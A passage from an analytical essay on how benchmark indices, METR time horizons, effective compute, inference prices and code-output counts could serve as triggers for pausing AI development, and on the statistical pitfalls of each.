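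The commenter proposed refitting the index with other common link functions to see whether the acceleration remains. Epoch's paper compares only how well two link functions fit and doesn't rerun the acceleration test with the second one. The commenter also suggested scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, or letting a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before and after it.

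Lewis expects the speed-up to survive a change of link function and to shrink only mildly if models are scored on older benchmarks. He wouldn't treat that as proof that the speed-up is real, but he would count its disappearance as much stronger evidence against it. He added tests of his own, such as using only benchmarks with similar discrimination, or simulating how far the curves would have to differ to produce the observed bend. The simulation would cast doubt on the finding if small differences were enough, and on his objection if it took distortions that nobody sees in the data.

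Lewis also grants that reasoning may matter more at higher levels of ability. If so, it would be correct to give reasoning more weight in the index as models improve, and changing the mix of tests would keep the index measuring what people care about.

So even the main critic doesn't expect the acceleration to vanish. Its size and generality remain in doubt, and the size is decisive for a trigger. If changes in the tests account for even a fifth of the rate after the break, Epoch's 1.85 falls to about 1.5, which is still a marked acceleration but well short of two.

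An evaluator could avoid much of this dispute by choosing a baseline that starts after September 2024. Reasoning models and reasoning tests were both common from then on, so the mixture should have changed less between the baseline and the present than it did across the break. However, the 2024 speed-up would then count as normal progress, so the rule would fire only if the pace doubled again.

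## The length of task an AI agent can finish

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled people's work. Everybody understands hours of work, whereas a point on the Epoch index has no meaning outside the index. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

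### From a stopwatch to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

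METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. METR also runs each agent on every task several times (currently six) and scores the results automatically.

For each agent, METR fits an S-curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the task's length, *t*:

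ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

β is the drop in the log-odds of success each time task length doubles, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. If β is 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR therefore found the exponential growth in its data without building it into the method.

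A 50% success rate can mean that an agent solves half the tasks every time or that it solves every task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that actual results fall between the two. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

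### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up in 2024. That August, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

In January, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. This raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models, none older than GPT-4. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

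The last column of this table shows 196 days, METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019, divided by each of the other doubling times.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 1 |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 1.2 |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 1.8 |
| January 2026 tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.5 |
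| January 2026 tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.2 |
| November 2026 tasks | About 3.6 months | 1.8 |

A twofold rule comparing the period since 2024 with the whole trend would have triggered a pause on the revised tasks but not on the original ones, although the AI systems were largely the same. METR considers the revised suite an improvement, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that the two versions measure slightly different things.

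The 3.6-month doubling time comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress is 1.94 times as fast as the doubling every seven months that METR originally announced, and 2.1 times as fast as the pace before 2024, which *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts at about a threefold increase a year. A rule that triggers a pause when progress reaches twice the baseline rate would therefore fire with the pre-2024 baseline but not with METR's original figure.

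According to that post, a response to the January revision, growth would fall below tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

The November update also covers work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are ordinal, so they show improvement but can't be used to calculate its rate.

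### Hours or doublings

A trigger based on hours gained rather than doublings would fire almost constantly. If task length doubles steadily every seven months, each year's gain in hours is 3.3 times the previous year's.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That upgrade added about seven hours, which is more than all earlier progress combined. But any step that more than doubles the horizon, such as the one from one second to three, adds more than all the progress before it.

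The same upgrade amounted to 1.3 doublings, or one every two months. That is still 3.5 times the seven-month pace, but the measurement is too rough to support the figure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if Opus 4.5's five hours were exact, the upgrade could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 3.7 doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

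So a trigger based on time horizons should use their doubling time, estimated from many models. The doubling time was nearly constant in the early trend.

### A test score in units of time

The logarithm of an agent's horizon rises roughly in line with the number of tasks the agent solves. METR's 228 tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, a range of roughly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range, there would be about 14 tasks for each doubling. Each time an agent's horizon doubled, its S-curve would move one doubling to the right and the agent would solve about 14 more tasks, or 6% of the total. A horizon that doubles every seven months would then mean a score that rises by about ten percentage points a year.

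The real tasks are less evenly spread, and METR gives less weight to tasks in large groups of similar ones. Still, Nguyen and Fithian found the relationship very close. They estimated an ability score for each model, much as Epoch does, then stretched and shifted the scores to fit METR's chart without converting them into time. The results were almost identical to METR's published horizons.

The exponential shape comes from the human completion times. Kwa and colleagues give five example tasks that take people 3 seconds, 1 minute, 9 minutes, 56 minutes and 8 hours. An agent that learned to do the next longest task each year would gain tasks at a steady rate, but its horizon would grow 6-fold to 20-fold a year because the task lengths are that far apart.

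This doesn't make the exponential growth false. METR timed people separately from testing the agents, so task length could have turned out to be unrelated to how hard AI systems find a task. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own tests on video understanding, and the job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, as cases where human time predicted AI success poorly. On METR's software tasks it predicts success well, so the horizon is meaningful there. But a straight line on METR's chart isn't independent evidence that ability grows exponentially. Anyone who doubts that equal steps in a test score are equal steps in ability has the same reason to doubt that each doubling of the horizon is an equal step.

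### Where the task sets meet

The bend that Lewis sees in METR's trend occurs where horizons stop depending on the single-step SWAA actions and start depending on the longer tasks. If a year of progress produced one doubling on the short set and two on the long set, the trend would become twice as steep there even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

Kwa and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the short actions. The growth rate for 2023–2025 on the remaining tasks was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025 on all the tasks. That is good evidence about the data up to March 2025. But on the January 2026 tasks, growth since 2023 was 1.5 times as fast as over the whole period, so the check doesn't settle whether the later acceleration is real. METR also didn't run the pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so its long-term trend combines their scores on the old suite with later models' scores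 on the new one.

In a note for METR, a researcher who co-wrote the original paper considers the quality of the short set unimportant for the long-run trend, since it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That is reasonable for a trend over six years, but the difference matters a good deal for a baseline. GPT-4, released 49 months after GPT-2, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every 5.6 months if GPT-2's was half a second, or every eight months if it was three seconds. The current rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, would be 1.6 times the first rate and 2.2 times the second.

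Nguyen and Fithian found another irregularity at longer task lengths. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, and found that it is nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, so growing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than growing from 30 minutes to five hours. On held-out tasks, their curves predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried.

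The leading models crossed this flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a horizon of about an hour. Suppose crossing it took a third of the improvement that a tenfold increase in the horizon takes elsewhere. At a steady pace of progress, an accurately measured horizon would grow three times as fast for a while and then slow down again, and a twofold rule would fire even though progress had not sped up.

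METR's straight line mostly smooths this burst away, so its estimates are closer to ability scores than to Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. The corrected horizons better measure how long a task an agent can finish, but they would make a worse trigger. An evaluator who wants a rate would do better to use the ability scores and convert them into hours only to explain them.

### Few long tasks, and few timed ones

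As models improve, fewer of METR's tasks remain difficult for them. *How to game the METR plot* observed that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's measured horizon considerably. For instance, if 14 tasks cover two doublings, solving two more adds about 22% to the horizon, or two months of progress at a seven-month doubling time.

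Repeated runs help less than independent runs would, because agents tend to solve a task every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have had unanimous results if the runs were independent, but 83% did.

The January revision reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Four months later, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR also changed its testing software in January. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most such changes to noise and the new tasks, but a growth rate based on those two models would have changed a great deal.

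The human times are uncertain too. METR had usable measurements for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in the whole suite lack valid human times. The measured times also depend on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

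Errors in the human times distort a horizon more than its doubling time. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

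A slope ratio can stay accurate even when some errors grow with task length. If overestimates increase steadily with length, so that each true doubling counts as 1.2 doublings, the old and new rates are both 20% too high and their ratio is unaffected. An error that affects only long tasks is more dangerous because it can distort the ratio. Suppose METR's estimates are correct up to four hours and double the true length beyond that. An agent whose true horizon grows from two hours to eight then appears to go from two to 16, which is three doublings instead of two, so steady progress looks 1.5 times as fast as before.

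Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this possibility about the 2025 acceleration, since most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to test it. Timing more people on tasks longer than eight hours would improve a trigger more than testing more models would, though it is slow and expensive.

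### Half the time or four times in five

Few people would hand over work to an agent that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon and followed a similar trend. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same curve. It fits just two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon and the slope β. If all agents had the same β, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both would have the same doubling time.

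An agent that gets better at very long tasks has a flatter curve, meaning a lower β, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it hasn't become worse at anything. With β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, and with β at 0.5 it is 2.8 doublings below. That change would cancel more than three months of progress at a pace of one doubling every seven months. Requiring both horizons to accelerate would therefore add little protection against error.

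A 99% horizon would suit dangerous or expensive work better, but METR can't measure one. In the note, the paper's co-author estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

Success in real work may also grow at a different rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, even where horizons were much shorter (40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks). A constant gap like that wouldn't affect a slope ratio. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons with records of AI use by OpenAI and Google staff. Horizons inferred from models' Epoch scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also reports that OpenAI's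 real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

If that difference lasts, a trigger based on METR's tasks would overstate how fast AI is becoming useful for research. But the record covers only four months, and Naam compares it with extrapolated horizons rather than measured ones. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

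### The curve that should have flattened

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by their account growth had already begun to level off.

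The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a model that is 10% off the line counts the same whether its horizon is five minutes or three hours. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, counts about 1,000 times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve, and over a few months almost any growth looks like a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with METR's fit is unfair, and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

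The S-curve does, however, imply a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. A curve of this kind is steepest at half its maximum height, and the best horizons measured around June 2025, when this one was steepest, were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the original tasks, but its interval extended down to 110, so its true horizon could still have been below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 was clearly above it, since even the lower end of its interval was 318 minutes.

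Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for the reasoning that companies have trained into them since late 2024. Each new technology speeds up growth for a while, so growth across a series of them can look exponential until the last one levels off. They estimate that the base-model curve was steepest in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would be steepest in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

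At a seven-month doubling time, METR's line would have risen from about one hour in February 2025 to between five and six hours in July 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, five months before that, and Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours in November. The November tasks are different, which weakens the comparison, but models have clearly exceeded both forecasts. These results don't refute the general idea, because a further breakthrough could have kept growth going, and Ge and colleagues say their model can't predict breakthroughs.

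METR says it did not fit an S-curve because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### How a horizon becomes infinite

Growth in horizons could also accelerate without AI helping with AI research. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth so far to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an average of one mistake for every hour of human work in a task, and any mistake it fails to correct ruins the result. If λ is the number of uncorrected mistakes per hour, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is e^(−λ*t*), and the 50% horizon is ln 2/λ. If the agent catches an extra two mistakes in every hundred each year, λ falls by 0.02 a year, and the horizon grows by a larger percentage each year.

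| Year | Mistakes caught (%) | Uncorrected per hour | 50% horizon (hours) | Growth in horizon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.10 | 6.9 | |
| 1 | 92 | 0.08 | 8.7 | 25 |
| 2 | 94 | 0.06 | 11.6 | 33 |
| 3 | 96 | 0.04 | 17.3 | 50 |
| 4 | 98 | 0.02 | 34.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The agent improves by the same amount every year, but its horizon grows superexponentially and becomes infinite on a fixed date. Over the same five years, its success rate on eight-hour tasks rises from 45% to 100% in yearly steps of 8 to 15 percentage points, which is fast but far from explosive.

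Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of scale. Longitude behaves similarly near the North Pole, where a walker can pass through many degrees in a few steps without moving any faster.

An agent can have an infinite 50% horizon without being perfectly reliable. If it succeeded on 60% of tasks at every length, its success rate would never fall to 50%, so its 50% horizon would be infinite, but it would have no 80% horizon.

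In the note for METR, the co-author accepts that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become superexponential. It is very uncertain when that will happen and how sharply growth will accelerate. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing the one number that controls this effect moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

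So a halved doubling time is not enough to show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. A pause rule based on time horizons therefore needs a separate condition on the cause of the speedup, like Anthropic's and Davidson's, even more than a rule based on test scores does. An evaluator can also compare the horizon with success rates on tasks of a fixed length, because those rates stay finite when the horizon becomes infinite. The tasks would have to be long enough that agents still fail some of them, and METR has the most trouble finding and timing tasks that long.

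## Effective compute and other efficiency measures

Benchmark scores, ratings and time horizons describe what AI systems can do, but they don't show whether a company improved its models by buying more chips or by using its chips better. Effective compute treats these as separate factors, multiplying physical training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, by the efficiency of the training method. If a new method needs a third of the computation to reach the same result as an old one, it is three times as efficient, and 100 units of computation with the new method are equivalent to 300 with the old one.

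Computation has a true zero, so "three times as much" is meaningful for effective compute in a way that it isn't for Elo ratings or the Epoch index. Effective compute can also be measured with a less precise scoring scale. A researcher who compares two training methods directly only needs to know when their models perform equally well, and stretching the scale doesn't change which models tie. The choice of test still matters, because two models that tie in mathematics may differ greatly in writing ability.

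### Nine, eighteen or eighty-one

Anthropic uses effective compute in a footnote to explain what "double the rate of progress" means. If a company triples its training computation in a baseline year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two baseline years of progress into one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

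Because growth factors multiply over time, making progress *s* times as fast raises the yearly factor to the power *s*. If the baseline is ninefold growth a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth, while 18-fold growth is only 1.3 times the baseline pace. On the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold threshold would mean growth of about 59,000-fold if the pace held for a year. Counting in doublings avoids the powers, since ninefold growth is 3.2 doublings and 81-fold growth is 6.3.

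A company can get from 9 to 81 in several ways:

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Pace of efficiency gains | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 | 1 |
| 3× | 9× | 27× | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3× | 27× | 81× | 3 | 2 |
| 9× | 9× | 81× | 2 | 2 |
| 27× | 3× | 81× | 1 | 2 |

If the company keeps tripling its computation, efficiency gains have to come three times as fast before the overall pace of progress doubles. Davidson's alarm, which goes off when the pace of software progress doubles, would therefore go off when the overall pace is only 1.5 times what it was. In the last row, the company doubles its overall pace just by buying more chips, which wouldn't satisfy Anthropic's condition on the cause.

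Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress. In a standard economic model that Ord reviews, the speed of progress is proportional to research labour raised to a power of at most one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If that power is one half, doubling the labour speeds up progress by only 41%, and doubling the speed takes four times the labour.

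### From a sixfold gain to a sixtyfold one

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to train models with and without a given improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured the computation each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced that computation by less than half. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, the network design that language researchers used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold increase, so an evaluator can't calculate a company's total efficiency gain by multiplying the gains from its individual improvements.

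The other way is to infer efficiency from models that companies have already released. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability on the paper's original scale and *F* is its training computation. The slope *k* is how much capability a proportional increase in computation brings, and *b* is the quality of the training method. Finding *k* takes several models of different sizes that a company trained in the same way. Only three families, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, had enough data. Their average *k* was 0.168.

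Among record-setting models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A company could have got the same rise in capability by multiplying its computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50. The first two LLaMA families give fivefold and fourfold gains, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the researchers don't know why. Using the models with the highest *b* at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

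Other estimates vary even more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. Eli's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports 2.5- to 3.5-fold for a fixed perplexity or a fixed score on the exam benchmarks MMLU and GPQA, and gives an overall guess of 6.3-fold.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model, then averages the trends using subjective weights. This measures how fast the training computation needed to match old achievements falls, which may differ from how fast the frontier moves. A small model can catch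 up with little training computation through distillation, in which it learns from a larger model's answers, but that figure leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Same data and model size | 1.6× | 0.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.1 |
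| Eli | Fixed perplexity, MMLU or GPQA score | 2.5–3.5× | 1.3–1.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | Record-setting models | 6× | 2.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | Highest-quality training methods | 9× | 3.2 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60× | 5.9 |

Part of the gap comes from differences in what people count as software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain might come from better training data, which Gundlach's 1.6 excludes by design. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

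Even if an evaluator sticks to one method, its errors don't cancel in a slope ratio as errors in human task times largely do for METR's doubling time. This is because software progress is a remainder, the part of the gain in capability that more computation can't explain. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates a near-doubling of capability growth to April 2024. If training computation grew 4.5-fold a year both before and after, the figure that Eli uses, software progress sped up by a factor of 3.0 with the *k* from LLaMA 3.1, 4.4 with the average *k*, and 7.6 with the *k* from LLaMA 2. The same event that just missed a twofold threshold in capability therefore easily passes it in software, though by an unknown margin.

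### Gains that grow with the budget

All these estimates become harder to interpret if a better method saves a larger share of computation in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this for the biggest change in their study, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Their LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as their Transformers to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes larger models. The smaller improvements made after the first Transformers did not show this pattern.

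When these curves are extended to 2023 levels of training compute, switching to early Transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold. A better split of compute between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold for 2012–2023.

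The result is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But even a weaker version of the result would be a problem for a trigger, because the measured rate of software progress would depend on which old method the evaluator compares new models with.

Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each word. The series gains 63% in efficiency every year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers, because it is always about twice as efficient as they are. The series introduces no new methods after the first model, so the 63% comes entirely from training with more compute, which increases the design's advantage over LSTMs.

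Now suppose the company's computation starts doubling twice as often, so that it grows as much in one year as it used to in two. The company's measured annual gain over LSTMs then rises from 1.63-fold to 1.63², or 2.66-fold. A rule that fires when the rate of software progress doubles would fire, though the company only bought more chips. The main advantage of an efficiency measure is supposed to be that it separates software progress from added hardware.

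Total effective compute is a more reliable measure. If computation grows 4.1-fold a year, total effective compute grows 6.7-fold in LSTM units and 4.1-fold in ordinary Transformer units. The speed-up squares both yearly factors, so the slope ratio is two in either unit. This holds as long as the new method's advantage is a fixed power of computation, as it is in the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted.

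It also means that effective compute is a ratio scale only if efficiency gains are the same at every compute budget. If gains grow with the budget, changing the reference method multiplies the effective compute of large models by more than that of small ones, so "nine times as much" in one unit may be 20 times as much in another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that gains don't vary with scale, but acknowledges having too little data to test this.

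### What a fixed score costs

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

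The rate of decline depends on the task. It was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the fall was 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

These are costs of running a model, not of training it, and several kinds of change affect them. For example, a model may need fewer tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach a score of about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. The token count fell almost ninefold, but each token cost more with the newer model, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

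Chips also get cheaper, and companies change their profit margins. To remove these effects, *The Price of Progress* looks only at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because anyone can run them, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) places this figure next to two similar ones: an estimate that the training computation for a given performance halves every eight months, and Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year. These figures don't necessarily support one another, since a change that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train.

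Price would make a poor trigger. If a price war halved every price in one quarter, on top of the usual 47% fall, that quarter's pace would be 2.1 times normal without any extra technical progress. The measured pace could also slow when investors stop covering AI companies' losses, even if technical progress doesn't. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article raised a related objection that subsidised prices overstate how much cheaper the technology itself has become.

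The age of a score level also has a large effect. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter when the score is new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest the early decline is faster because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors arrive. They describe the later decline as half as fast, which is true of the percentages, but measured in halvings per quarter, the early decline is 2.8 times as fast. An evaluator who took the baseline from two-year-old score levels and the current rate from new ones would therefore find a large acceleration even if costs at every level fell along the same path.

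### What a company can see and outsiders can't

A company knows how much computation it used and can retrain old methods for comparison. Davidson wrote in 2025 that many AI companies were already measuring how quickly better algorithms cut their computing needs. Outsiders mostly have to guess. Suppose a company went from tripling its training computation each year to increasing it ninefold, without disclosing the change, while its efficiency kept tripling. Its effective compute would then grow 27-fold a year. An outsider who inferred that growth from the models' abilities, but assumed computation was still tripling, would conclude that efficiency had risen ninefold rather than threefold, which is twice the true pace on a logarithmic scale.

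Spending on computing gives a rough idea of how much compute goes into training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But those totals include the cost of serving customers and don't show how much went into training any one model.

Reasoning models make the definition less clear, because their scores also depend on how long they compute before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, but made the models more expensive to run. If an evaluator lets new models compute for longer than old ones, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the extra computation at the time of use. A fairer comparison would fix the running cost as well as the score.

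Davidson's speed condition requires three years' worth of progress, which is an eightfold cut in his example. A single tenfold gain would also meet this condition, even if progress returned to normal the next day, so it doesn't exclude every one-off jump.

The computation used to run AI models is also hard to measure. Epoch AI found that the arithmetic capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Measured in doublings, the capacity to run agents grew 1.6 times as fast. Anyone who wants to include this computation in effective compute must first choose between such measures.

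Faster growth in effective compute does not necessarily speed up capability growth by the same proportion. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.46 capability units with the *k* from LLaMA 2 and 0.28 with the *k* from LLaMA 3.1. If *k* fell by that much between the baseline and the present, doubling the growth rate of effective compute would speed up capability growth by only about 20%. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, so the decline in *k* is a possibility to check rather than an established trend.

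Some efficiency gains let a company run more copies of a model without making the model more capable. If a company halves the computation needed to run a model, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. It matters for a pause trigger because the company can put the extra copies to work on AI research, but neither a measure of training computation nor a capability index will detect it.

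The most trustworthy version of this metric would probably come from the companies themselves, with an auditor checking it. The auditor would choose a recent training method as the reference, have the company train models of several sizes with both the reference and its newest method, and compare how much computation each method needs to reach the same performance on a fixed set of tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that gains over an old method can keep growing after progress over current methods has stopped, so an old method would make a bad reference. If the sixfold estimate is about right, matching a frontier model with last year's method would take several times the computation used to train the frontier model. The auditor would therefore have to extrapolate from smaller runs, where gains that grow with scale are hardest to see.

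## Counts of research output

Companies could also track what their research produces. Papers, code changes merged into a company's main codebase, experiments, training-speed records and solved problems can all be counted from a true zero, so "twice as many this year" has a clear meaning. But the comparison measures progress only if this year's paper or problem is worth as much as last year's.

Papers are probably the least reliable unit, because AI has made them so easy to write. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) describes a massive rise in paper submissions and a significant fall in their quality.

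### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Code per day is a rate, so if each line counts as one unit of progress, the slope ratio is eight, enough to trigger even a rule with a fivefold threshold. A rule based on growth in the daily amount would have no baseline growth to divide by, because the amount was flat from 2021 to 2024.

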